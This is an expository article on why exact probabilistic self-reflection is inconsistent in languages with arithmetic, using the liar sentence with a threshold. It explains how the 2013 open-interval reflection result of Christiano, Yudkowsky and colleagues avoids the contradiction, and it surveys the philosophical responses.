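# Why exact probabilistic reflection is inconsistent and open-interval reflection is not

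## Probabilities for sentences that mention their own probability

In logic and formal epistemology, a probabilistic reflection principle is a rule about how a probability distribution must treat statements about its own probabilities. The obvious rule is exact. If a sentence has probability 0.7, the distribution should give probability 1 to the statement that the sentence has probability 0.7. In any language that contains basic arithmetic, this rule leads to a contradiction through a sentence equivalent to the statement that its own probability is below some threshold. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a slightly weaker rule is consistent. The distribution need only give probability 1 to the statement that a sentence's probability lies in a given open interval, for every such interval with rational endpoints that contains the true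 value. Understanding why this small change matters requires some care about what has a probability, and about the difference between a probability and the symbol meant to stand for it.

### Sentences instead of events

Textbook probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. For example, the event that a die shows an even number is the set {2, 4, 6}. Many philosophers and computer scientists instead assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Campbell-Moore (2016) gives the relevant reason in *Self-Referential Probability*: sentences have syntax. A sentence is a string of symbols and can be given a code number, so a language that includes arithmetic can refer indirectly to its own sentences. A bare set of outcomes has no such structure. Working with sentences also lets us write down a statement about probabilities before settling in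 which circumstances it is true, which is the hard step for self-referential statements.

People can end up with such a language without any interest in paradox. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from inductive logic, which tries to analyse scientific reasoning by assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Hilary Putnam wanted the language of such a logic to be rich enough to express the hypotheses of empirical science. That requires mathematics, or at least arithmetic, and a language with enough arithmetic can form sentences that refer to themselves.

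### Coherence

An assignment ℙ of numbers to sentences is a probability distribution only if it is *coherent*, and the standard definition of coherence uses models. A theory is a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the axioms are true, and every sentence of the language is either true or false in it. A sentence that the axioms don't settle is true in some models and false in others. ℙ is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the models so that, for each sentence φ, ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

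Suppose that only three models carry any weight, and take two sentences A and B that the axioms leave open:

| Model | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.5 | true | false |
| M₂ | 0.3 | true | true |
| M₃ | 0.2 | false | true |

Then ℙ(A) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and ℙ(B) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. "A and B" is true only in M₂, so it has probability 0.3. "A or B" is true in all three models, so it has probability 1, although it need not be a theorem.

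There is an equivalent definition that never mentions models. It consists of rules for the sentences themselves:

- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ (additivity);
- ℙ(φ) = 1 if φ is a theorem;
- ℙ(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction;
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ) if the theory proves φ and ψ equivalent.

In the example, additivity for A and B is the equation 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.5. It is easy to check that weighted models obey the rules. The surprising part is the converse, that any assignment of probabilities that obeys the rules comes from some weighting of models. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, tentatively credits this theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman. The proof builds a model at random. It goes through a list of all the sentences and, at each one that the earlier choices leave open, adds either the sentence or its negation, with the conditional probabilities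 given by ℙ. In the example, it adds A with probability 0.8 and then B with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so it adds both with probability 0.3, which is the weight of M₂. The resulting set of sentences is complete and consistent, so it has a model, and the chance that φ is true in that model is ℙ(φ).

The 2013 draft by Christiano and his co-authors left out the rule that equivalent sentences have the same probability. Readers of an online commentary, *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, then found that they could not derive even ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) = ℙ(ψ ∧ φ) from the other rules. Without any rules, ℙ is just a function from strings to numbers, and those are two different strings. One reader noticed that adding the missing rule makes the rule about contradictions redundant. If q is a contradiction, additivity gives ℙ(q) = ℙ(q ∧ q) + ℙ(q ∧ ¬q). Both conjunctions are equivalent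 to q, so ℙ(q) = 2ℙ(q), and ℙ(q) must be 0. The requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 is still necessary, because weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on two models would satisfy all four rules.

A coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic must give probability 1 to everything the axioms prove, however long the proof. Yuan's example is the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A person with no means of computing it will give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, but a coherent distribution gives one digit probability 1 and the rest 0. It can be uncertain only about what the axioms leave open, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic itself. The problems that self-reference causes for coherent distributions therefore don't come from limited time or computing power.

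### The probability and the symbol for it

So far, we have described ℙ from outside the language. To express probabilities within the language, we add a new function symbol P. We write 'φ' for the code number of φ. Then P('φ') is a term of the language, like "2 + 2", and its intended value is ℙ(φ). But a model interprets P like any other symbol, so if the theory has no axioms about P, different models can give P('φ') quite different values.

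In the example with three models, suppose that P('A') has the value 0.8 in M₁ and 0.1 in both M₂ and M₃. The actual probability ℙ(A) is still 0.8, so A is more likely than not under this distribution. The sentence "P('A') > 1/2" is meant to express that fact, but it is true only in M₁, so its probability is 0.5.

The probability a coherent ℙ assigns to a sentence can differ by any amount from the value its models give to the symbol P for that sentence. For example, "0 = 0" is a theorem, so ℙ(0 = 0) = 1 for every coherent ℙ. Yet every model with any weight might interpret P('0 = 0') as 0, and then the sentence "P('0 = 0') = 1" has probability 0. Coherence allows this because its rules only concern how weights add up, and here they add up correctly.

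For P to denote ℙ as intended, a further rule must relate P('φ') to ℙ(φ). Reflection principles are rules of this kind, and they differ in how strictly they relate the two.

### The liar with a threshold

The sentences that make trouble for the tightest rules come from a standard tool of logic, the diagonal lemma: for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves D equivalent to F('D'). Gödel used the same device to construct a sentence equivalent to the statement of its own unprovability. Applied to the formula "P(x) < p", where p is a rational number above 0 and at most 1, the lemma yields a sentence G for which the theory proves

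G ↔ P('G') < p.

Call the sentence G, which states that P(G) < p, the *liar with threshold p*. Only thresholds with 0 < p ≤ 1 are of interest. Since P takes values between 0 and 1, G is false when p = 0 and true when p > 1. Campbell-Moore works mostly with p = 1/2. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky 2013) phrases a version with p = 0.3 in the second person: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

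G is true in exactly those models that give P('G') a value below p. Set p = 1/2 and let P('G') be 0.9 in M₁, 0.2 in M₂ and 0.4 in M₃. Then G is true in M₂ and M₃, so ℙ(G) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. None of the three models gives P('G') the correct value, 0.5, but this is not a contradiction because we have not yet required them to.

The ordinary liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If a language had a predicate True that applied to exactly the codes of its true sentences, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true", and λ would be true if and only if it was not. Alfred Tarski concluded that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues point out that if a distribution gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, a formula defining the distribution would also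 define truth, so arithmetic contains no such formula.

Probability 1 is in general a weaker notion than truth. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) compare the two in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*. One version of the truth paradox needs two principles: every provable sentence is true, and if a sentence A is true, then A. The counterpart of the first is plausible for probability, since theorems should get probability 1. The counterpart of the second would be that if A has probability 1, then A. Most philosophers of probability see no reason to accept this, because a proposition can have probability 1 without being necessary. Probability in general therefore lacks the second principle, but exact reflection restores it for statements about the distribution's own probabilities.

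### Alice's promotion

A situation can have the structure of G without involving code numbers. Campbell-Moore describes one, adapted from an example by Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She cannot hide what she thinks, so she will get the promotion exactly if her confidence that she will get it is below 1/2. If Alice knows all this, what should her confidence be? At 0.9 she can work out that she will not be promoted, and at 0.1 that she will.

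Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person never learns that her own opinions on a matter reliably point the wrong way. If they are right, Alice should not believe the set-up, since she might be mistaken about her boss. This answer doesn't help with G, because the equivalence between G and "P('G') < p" is a theorem of arithmetic, and a coherent distribution gives it probability 1.

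### Why not ban such sentences

A more drastic response is to use a language in which G cannot be formed. One option is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can mention only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Another is to treat "the probability of … is at least r" as an operator like "not", which attaches to a sentence itself rather than to its code number.

Both designs can handle many statements about probabilities of probabilities. Campbell-Moore borrows Gaifman's example of a weather forecaster who announces a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a 70 per cent chance that later this evening the chance of rain will be 80 per cent. Such higher-order statements are useful, for instance for describing what one person believes about another's beliefs, but one can use them without accepting G.

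Her stronger argument is that the operator language cannot generalize over sentences. "Every theorem has probability 1" is an axiom of the subject, but stating it as a single sentence requires quantifying over sentences, and the operator language can only state its instances one by one. It cannot express "Chris is unsure about something" even that way, because no list of instances is equivalent to an existential claim. The natural remedy is to apply P to the code numbers of sentences and quantify over numbers in the ordinary way. With enough arithmetic in the background, the diagonal lemma then yields G.

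Ordinary speech also makes a ban hard to draw up. Suppose a candidate for prime minister says she has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If she wins, her remark was about itself, though its wording didn't show this. The example, also Campbell-Moore's, extends a point Saul Kripke made about truth in 1975.

### Where the question arose

Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed weakening reflection instead of the language. He brought the idea to a workshop held from 11 to 18 November 2012 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI (2013) lists the four participants as Christiano, Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Herreshoff and Bárász, both of Google. According to Yudkowsky, they spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work, then found a promising one a day after the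 workshop was due to end. A draft titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* followed in March 2013.

Yudkowsky explains that the group wanted a reasoner that could trust its own conclusions. By Löb's theorem, a result closely related to Gödel's, the usual mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. An AI system that insisted on such a proof before building a successor or rewriting its own code would therefore have to accept weaker mathematics each time. The group hoped to solve this problem with probabilities. Yudkowsky adds that the draft had not done so. It proved that a suitable distribution exists but did not show how to compute one, and nobody had yet worked through the case of a self-modifying agent.

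The draft presents its result as a way around Tarski's undefinability theorem. The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reviews the usual responses to the liar paradox. One is to retreat to a hierarchy of languages. Another is to declare some sentences neither true nor false, but the draft objects that this puts no limit on how many sentences end up undefined, including many useful ones. It proposes instead a language that contains a symbol for its own probabilities in place of its own truth predicate.

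The distinction between sentences with and without P is easy to lose track of. In the first posted version of the paper, the main theorem stated reflection only for sentences of the original language, in which P does not occur. A reader replying to Yudkowsky's post correctly objected that this was trivial, since a distribution with no values except 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The statement was missing a prime mark. The proof also covered the extended language L′, where G rules out any such easy solution.

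## Why exact knowledge of one's own probabilities leads to contradiction

In the earlier example with three models, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the liar sentence G with threshold 1/2 had probability 0.5, but no model gave P('G') that value. If we correct this by setting P('G') to 0.5 in all three models, "P('G') < 1/2" is false in all of them, so ℙ(G) drops to 0. If we then set P('G') to 0, G becomes true in all of them and ℙ(G) rises to 1. Setting P('G') to 1 brings ℙ(G) back to 0. P('G') never equals ℙ(G), and changing the weights or adding models would not help.

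### Two forms of exact reflection

Exact reflection is the demand that they do agree. In its simplest form it concerns values. For every sentence φ and every number x,

if ℙ(φ) = x, then ℙ(P('φ') = x) = 1.

In terms of models, those that give P('φ') any value other than x must have a total weight of 0.

This form covers only values of x that the language can name. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) uses a language with names only for the rational numbers. That language has no term for √2/2, but a sentence can still have that probability, since the language can place the value above every smaller rational and below every larger one. Someone who required exact knowledge only of named values could therefore accept every step of the proof below and conclude that ℙ(G) is a number without a name.

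The gap closes if we ask about thresholds. For every sentence φ and every rational number r,

- if ℙ(φ) ≥ r, then ℙ(P('φ') ≥ r) = 1;
- if ℙ(φ) < r, then ℙ(P('φ') < r) = 1.

Every real number is either at least r or below r, so these conditions apply whether or not ℙ(φ) has a name. When ℙ(φ) is rational, they follow from certainty about its exact value. If ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is 0.2, it must also assign probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is below 0.3, because arithmetic proves that 0.2 is below 0.3. Philosophers usually call such conditions introspection principles, and think of ℙ as the degrees of belief, or credences, of an ideal agent.

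### The proof

Let G be the liar with threshold p, where p is above 0 and at most 1.

Suppose ℙ(G) is below p. Then, by exact reflection, "P('G') < p" has probability 1. G is provably equivalent to that sentence, so ℙ(G) = 1. Since p is at most 1, this contradicts the assumption that ℙ(G) is below p.

Suppose instead that ℙ(G) is at least p. By exact reflection, "P('G') ≥ p" has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to the negation of G, so ℙ(G) = 0. But p is above 0, which contradicts the assumption that ℙ(G) is at least p.

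With p = 0.3, the steps and their premises are as follows:

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| The theory proves G ↔ P('G') < 0.3. | Self-reference |
| Either ℙ(G) < 0.3 or ℙ(G) ≥ 0.3. | Classical logic |
| If ℙ(G) < 0.3, then ℙ(P('G') < 0.3) = 1. | Exact self-knowledge |
| In that case ℙ(G) = 1, which contradicts ℙ(G) < 0.3. | Coherence (equivalent sentences have the same probability) |
| If ℙ(G) ≥ 0.3, then ℙ(P('G') ≥ 0.3) = 1. | Exact self-knowledge |
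| In that case ℙ(¬G) = 1. | Coherence (equivalent sentences have the same probability) |
| So ℙ(G) = 0, which contradicts ℙ(G) ≥ 0.3. | Coherence (G and ¬G have probabilities that add up to 1) |

The probability of G cannot be exactly 0.3 either. If it were, the distribution would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is not below 0.3, and therefore probability 0 to G.

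The proof needs only a small part of coherence. The philosopher Michael Caie gives a version of it for an imaginary agent called Alpha and a threshold of 0.9. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) notes that the proof requires only that Alpha's credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1. The contradiction therefore also affects Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to standard probability in which an agent with little evidence can give low credence to both a sentence and its negation. The 2013 draft by Christiano and his co-authors gives a different refutation, which uses a two-way principle about intervals.

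### Why less confidence does not help

The principle may be too strong because it requires certainty. An agent whose credence is above a threshold might only need to think it more likely than not that her credence is above it. Caie used a principle of this kind in 2013. Schechter states it this way in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*: there could be a rational agent who has a credence above 1/2 in "my credence in φ is at least 1/2" whenever that is true, and above 1/2 in its negation whenever the negation is true.

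The liar sentence G with threshold 1/2, which is equivalent to "P('G') < 1/2", refutes this principle too. If ℙ(G) is at least 1/2, then "P('G') ≥ 1/2" has a probability above 1/2. This sentence is equivalent to ¬G, so ℙ(G) is below 1/2, which is a contradiction. If ℙ(G) is below 1/2, then "P('G') < 1/2" has a probability above 1/2. So G also has a probability above 1/2, which is again a contradiction.

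How much confidence is too much depends on the threshold. For the liar with threshold p, the contradiction stands if both of these conditions hold:

- when ℙ(G) is at least p, ℙ gives "P('G') ≥ p" a probability of more than 1 − p;
- when ℙ(G) is below p, ℙ gives "P('G') < p" a probability of at least p.

The sentence G is equivalent to ℙ(G) < p. If ℙ(G) ≥ p is true and the distribution gives that statement a probability above 1 − p, then its negation, G, has a probability below p, which is a contradiction. If ℙ(G) < p is true and the distribution gives that statement a probability of at least p, then G also has a probability of at least p, which is again a contradiction. With p = 0.3, the contradiction requires a confidence above 0.7 in the first case but only 0.3 or more in the second.

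Neither bound can be lower. If we allow a confidence of exactly 0.7 in "at least 0.3", ℙ can give G a probability of 0.3, which is then also its probability for "below 0.3". If we allow a confidence of 0.2 in "below 0.3" when that is true, ℙ can give G a probability of 0.2. Both assignments are coherent. Now suppose a principle requires confidence in the true side to exceed the same number c for every threshold. The liar with threshold p refutes this principle if c is at least p and at least 1 − p. Such a p exists only if c is at least 1/2. Caie's version, which sets c at 1/2, is therefore the weakest principle of this form that a liar of this kind can refute.

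### The jump at the threshold

Schechter remarks that Caie's principle is weak because it requires only that some rational agent could meet its condition, but strong because meeting the condition requires her to discriminate perfectly between credences on either side of 1/2. This requirement of perfect discrimination causes the contradiction.

If ℙ(G) were x, the sentence "P('G') < p" would have some probability f(x). Since G is equivalent to that sentence, coherence requires an x with f(x) = x. Under exact reflection, f(x) is 1 when x < p and 0 when x ≥ p, so no such x exists. The weaker conditions also rule out such an x. When x < p, they make f(x) at least p, and so greater than x. When x ≥ p, they make f(x) less than p, and so less than x.

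The jump can be tiny. Let p = 0.3, and suppose an agent's credence in "below 0.3" would be 0.3 if her credence in G were below 0.3, and 0.299 otherwise. She knows almost nothing about her own state of mind, but she still meets both conditions, since 0.3 is at least 0.3 and 1 − 0.299 = 0.701 is more than 0.7. She therefore cannot be coherent.

If f is continuous, on the other hand, a solution always exists. A continuous function from [0, 1] to itself must have f(x) = x for some x, because its graph cannot get from one side of the diagonal to the other without crossing it. Caie makes this point with a graph and an example. Suppose Alpha is certain of its credence only to within 0.05, and spreads its confidence evenly over that range. If its credence in the liar with threshold 0.9 is x, and x is between 0.85 and 0.95, then its credence in "my credence is above 0.9" is 10(x − 0.85). Coherence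 requires this to equal 1 − x, so x = 9.5/11, or about 0.864.

The same calculation works for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 and any sufficiently small margin of error w, and gives

ℙ(G) = (p + w)/(1 + 2w).

For p = 0.3, ℙ(G) is about 0.318 with a margin of 0.05 and about 0.3004 with a margin of 0.001, and it approaches 0.3 as the margin shrinks. At a margin of zero there is no solution, because an agent with a credence of exactly 0.3 would be certain that its credence was not below 0.3. An agent can therefore know its own probabilities to within any positive margin, but not exactly.

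### Giving up self-reference

Most philosophers who have written about the contradiction have given up something else. Their most conservative option is a language in which G cannot arise. The best argument for this option is that it makes exact self-knowledge consistent. Economists use structures called type spaces to describe players in games. In a type space, each possible world has its own probability measure over the worlds. Campbell-Moore notes that economists often assume the players are fully aware of their own beliefs. In her example of such a structure, someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells an agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue or red, the agent gives each of those colors a probability of 1/2. So in every world the agent considers possible, her probability for blue is 1/2, and she is certain of this. If probability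 is an operator that attaches to sentences, nothing in this language refers to itself.

The main drawback of such a language, as noted earlier, is that it cannot generalize over its own sentences. Also, anyone who wants to describe Alice and her insecure boss must add the equivalence between her promotion and her lack of confidence as an extra assumption, and the contradiction then returns. A hierarchy of credence symbols has a different problem. In the version Schechter describes, the lowest symbol, Cr₁, gives credence 0 to every sentence containing Cr₁ or any higher symbol. "0 = 0" can then have credence 1 while "0 = 0 or Cr₁(A) = 1" has credence 0, although both are theorems. So no level has a credence function that behaves normally over the whole language.

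Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, keep the language unchanged and question whether anyone should believe the equivalence. They distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it tracks the truth poorly, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers. They also prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably believe oneself to be about a subject. An anti-expert is someone whose opinions on a matter go against the truth, as Alice's do about her promotion. Their argument that one should never believe oneself to be an anti-expert starts from the same conflict as the proof above. Since nobody can believe the equivalence while being both introspective and coherent, they conclude that one should give up that belief.

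For Alice, this means disregarding what may be excellent evidence about her boss. Caie calls such a policy "ostrich rationality" and doubts that it is a form of rationality at all. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, adds that real people can sometimes become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. With G, the equivalence is a theorem, so this refusal isn't possible. Campbell-Moore points out that the contradiction requires only that G and "P('G') < p" have the same probability, not certainty that they are equivalent.

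### Giving up coherence

Caie (2013) proposed that a rational agent may have to be incoherent. To see why, we need one of the usual arguments for coherence, which appeals to accuracy. Let the point (c, d) represent an agent's credences in G and ¬G. Perfect accuracy is the point (1, 0) if G is true and (0, 1) if G is false. For every incoherent point, some coherent point is closer to both of these, so it seems nobody should ever be incoherent.

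Now take the liar with threshold 1/2 and an agent at the incoherent point (0.5, 1). Her credence in G is not below 1/2, so G is false, and her squared distance from the truth is 0.25. The coherent point (0.25, 0.75) is closer to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if she moved there, her credence in G would be below 1/2, so G would become true and her squared distance from the truth would be 1.125. The accuracy argument holds the facts fixed while the credences vary, which is impossible here because G's truth depends on her credence in G. Caie proposed that an agent should consider only the worlds that could be actual if she adopted the credences in question. By that standard, the squared distance is 0.25 for (0.5, 1) and at least 0.5 for every coherent point.

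Campbell-Moore rejects this standard because of its consequences. It can require agents to have negative credences and to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences. It can also require them to violate introspection, one of the principles that accepting incoherence was supposed to save. Its recommendations depend on how inaccuracy is measured, and they differ from those of the corresponding standard for bets. She suggests that agents should instead use their current credences to judge the accuracy of possible ones. She also thinks that agents in this situation should not bet in line with their credences.

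Caie also attacked an argument for coherence based on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the sentences to which she gives a probability of 0.7 are true. On Bas van Fraassen's account, an agent's credences are rational only if we could extend the set of sentences to one over which they are calibrated. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains why nobody can pass this test for a liar sentence G with threshold 0.5. If we add similar sentences to which the agent gives the same credence, they are all true if that credence is below 0.5, and all false otherwise. Either way, the proportion of truths does not match the credence. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent knows about her credences, so it would also count against a distribution with weaker self-knowledge. That seems to be a reason to doubt the test, since no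 possible credence in G passes it.

### Giving up classical logic

Caie defended coherence in his dissertation, two years before he argued against it, and questioned the proof's logic instead. The proof assumes that Alpha's credence is either above the threshold or not. Some treatments of the ordinary liar paradox give up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence or its negation holds, for the sentences that cause the paradox. If we do the same for statements about Alpha's credence in G, we can no longer argue by cases, so we can keep both coherence and introspection.

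Caie argues that anyone who gives up classical logic for the liar paradox should give it up here too, because the two paradoxes have the same structure. For everyone else, this is hard to accept. It may then be indeterminate whether a mind is more than 90 per cent confident of something, and Caie concedes that this may not fit theories on which each belief is a separate psychological state. Giving up classical logic may also not be enough, since Schechter derives a related paradox from a principle about conditional probability without using excluded middle.

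A less radical way to avoid both cases is to deny that a rational agent has any definite credence in G. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that the agent should suspend judgment. Suspending judgment fits naturally into theories of all-or-nothing belief, but it is less clear what it means in a theory that gives every sentence a number.

### Restating introspection

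Campbell-Moore thinks that philosophers have formulated introspection wrongly. Her version uses a truth predicate. If the sentence "P('φ') ≥ r" is true, it has probability 1, and if its negation is true, the negation has probability 1. This is more than a change of wording. We normally treat a sentence and the statement that it is true as interchangeable, but the ordinary liar paradox shows that no consistent theory in classical logic can do so in every case. In her theory, neither "P('G') ≥ p" nor its negation falls under the truth predicate, so the principle does not apply to G.

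The theory adapts Kripke's account of truth. We start with the sentences that involve neither truth nor probability, then declare other sentences true or false only once the earlier verdicts settle them. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and so far a sentence ψ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Its probability will end up between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever happens in the third world. We can therefore already declare "P('ψ') ≥ 0.3" true and "P('ψ') ≥ 0.7" false, but we can't yet decide "P('ψ') ≥ 0.5". Some sentences are never decided, and these have only a range of probabilities.

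Ordinary sentences, whose truth ultimately depends only on facts that don't involve truth or probability, still get exact values, and the restated principle is consistent for all sentences. But the ranges break familiar laws, so they are not coherent in the sense we defined. If λ is the ordinary liar sentence, the tautology "λ or not λ" has a lower probability of 0, and the contradiction "λ and not λ" has an upper probability of 1.

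### Weakening self-knowledge

Anyone who wants to keep self-reference, coherence and classical logic must give up exact self-knowledge. Caie considered this option and was not satisfied. He grants that real people's confidence about their own credences probably varies continuously, but he sees no reason why perfect access to one's own mind should be impossible or irrational. If rationality requires some sensitivity to one's own mental states, it would be odd for it to forbid perfect sensitivity.

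The mathematical question isn't answered by replying that rationality makes demands nobody can always meet, because this reply doesn't supply a distribution that meets them. Caie also finds it implausible that someone who has done nothing wrong could be unable to avoid irrationality. He compares the situation to a puzzle in which a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo and believes that Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses, so he will think he should have chosen the other.

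Caie's objection has more force against a theory of rational people than against a definition of ℙ. No coherent distribution over a language with enough arithmetic can satisfy exact reflection, just as no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, and neither fact needs a psychological explanation. The weaker view of self-knowledge also has independent support. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Cieśliński and colleagues keep classical logic, self-reference and axioms close to the standard ones for probability. They prove that one cannot consistently add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The corresponding axiom for probabilities below 1 fails too. They observe that this agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's position, which he defends on different grounds, that our own mental states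 are not always open to us.

These two results concern axioms, to which the distribution itself assigns probability 1. That makes each axiom inconsistent on its own, whereas the two-case proof needs both halves of exact reflection. Cieśliński and colleagues also show that a principle in the opposite direction is consistent: if the statement that φ has probability 1 itself has probability 1, then φ has probability 1.

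Christiano and his co-authors weakened the self-knowledge requirement by much less than Caie's margin of 0.05. Under open-interval reflection, a distribution with ℙ(φ) = 0.299 must still be certain that P('φ') is below 0.3, and one with ℙ(φ) = 0.301 must be certain that it is above 0.3. The distribution may be uncertain about which side of 0.3 the value lies on only when ℙ(φ) is exactly 0.3.

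## How open-interval reflection assigns the liar a probability

The liar sentence needs only this one permitted uncertainty. *Open-interval reflection* is the following condition on ℙ, for every sentence φ of the language with the symbol P and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If ℙ(φ) is 0.7, then "0.6 < P('φ') < 0.8" has probability 1, and so does "0.699 < P('φ') < 0.701". The interval can extend beyond 0 or 1, so the condition also gives one-sided bounds. For example, 0.7 lies in (−1, 0.8), so "P('φ') < 0.8" has probability 1. The blog post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) states the condition as two one-sided rules, one for "above a" and one for "below a". This version is equivalent, because if two statements each have probability 1, so does their conjunction.

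The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* stresses that the condition belongs to a meta-language, in which we talk about ℙ. ℙ therefore doesn't assign a probability to the conditional as a whole.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* turns the condition into a test for a coherent distribution ℙ. For each sentence φ and each rational interval (a, b) that contains ℙ(φ), we put the sentence "a < P('φ') < b" on an infinite list. ℙ passes the test if it gives probability 1 to every sentence on the list. The list depends on ℙ, so we can't add it to the axioms of arithmetic before we have chosen ℙ.

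### The closed converse

A rule that runs only from ℙ(φ) to P('φ') can look toothless. One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* asked whether ℙ could satisfy it trivially, by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P('φ') < b". Coherence prevents this. P('φ') has a single value in each model, so "P('φ') < 0.5" and "P('φ') > 0.5" can't both have probability 1. Christiano replied that the principle also implies a converse, with closed intervals in place of open ones:

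if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To prove this *closed converse*, suppose that ℙ(φ) lies outside [a, b]. If it is above b, it lies in the open interval (b, 2), so "b < P('φ') < 2" has probability 1. That sentence contradicts "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b", which therefore has probability 0. If ℙ(φ) is below a, the interval (−1, a) gives the same result. Therefore "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b" can have positive probability only if ℙ(φ) lies in [a, b].

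If "0.6 ≤ P('φ') ≤ 0.8" has a probability of even 0.001, then ℙ(φ) is between 0.6 and 0.8. Someone in the same discussion called this the strangest part of the result. It holds because whenever ℙ(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. ℙ can't assign probability 1/2 to "P('φ') = 0.2" and 1/2 to "P('φ') = 0.8", because ℙ(φ) would then have to equal both numbers.

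### The only value left for the liar

Let G be the liar with threshold p, where p is above 0 and at most 1. The principle rules out every value of ℙ(G) except p:

- If ℙ(G) < p, then ℙ(G) lies in (−1, p), so "P('G') < p" has probability 1. As in the old proof, ℙ(G) is then 1, which is not below p.
- If ℙ(G) > p, then ℙ(G) lies in (p, 2), so "P('G') > p" has probability 1. That sentence is incompatible with G, so ℙ(G) = 0, which is not above p.

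Every coherent distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection therefore has ℙ(G) = p. The excerpt from the 2013 draft that MIRI published argues that we lose very little by assigning intermediate probabilities like this, because in practice we must treat most meaningful assertions probabilistically anyway.

The old proof doesn't rule out ℙ(G) = p under open-interval reflection. That proof used exact reflection to show that ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') being at least p, and coherence then gave ℙ(G) = 0. When ℙ(G) = p, open-interval reflection could establish that probability of 1 only if some open interval contained p but no number below it. The interval (p, 2) contains no number below p, but it doesn't contain p either, because an open interval excludes its endpoints. Any open interval that does contain p also contains numbers slightly below it. For p = 0.3, we can use (0.29, 0.31),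 (0.2999, 0.3001) or something narrower, but each interval allows P('G') to be below 0.3.

The statements that P('G') is within 1/n of 0.3, for every whole number n, don't logically imply that P('G') ≥ 0.3, even taken together. A real number that close to 0.3 for every n must equal 0.3, but a proof can use only finitely many of these statements, and any finite number of them leaves room for a value slightly below 0.3. Coherence therefore doesn't require ℙ to give "P('G') ≥ 0.3" probability 1.

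From outside, we can see that ℙ(G) is not below p, so G is false if we read P as ℙ. Yudkowsky draws the same conclusion about his 30 per cent version. But this reasoning uses the exact value of ℙ(G), and open-interval reflection gives ℙ only approximations to that value.

### The case p = 0.3

For the liar with threshold 0.3, the principle and coherence together determine most of the probabilities we might ask about:

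| Statement | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P('G') < 0.2999 | 0 | ℙ(G) lies in (0.2999, 2) |
| P('G') < 0.3 | 0.3 | Equivalent to G |
| P('G') = 0.3 | at most 0.7 | Incompatible with G |
| P('G') ≥ 0.3 | 0.7 | Equivalent to ¬G |
| P('G') < 0.3001 | 1 | ℙ(G) lies in (−1, 0.3001) |

The table also shows why the converse needs closed intervals. The statement "0.2999 < P('G') < 0.3" has probability 0.3, yet ℙ(G) equals the endpoint 0.3, so it does not lie strictly between the two bounds.

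In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky says informally that you should assign about a 30 per cent chance to your probability being "a tiny bit under" 0.3, and a 70 per cent chance to its being a tiny bit over. This fits the table but is more specific than necessary, because some or all of the 70 per cent could go to its being exactly 0.3.

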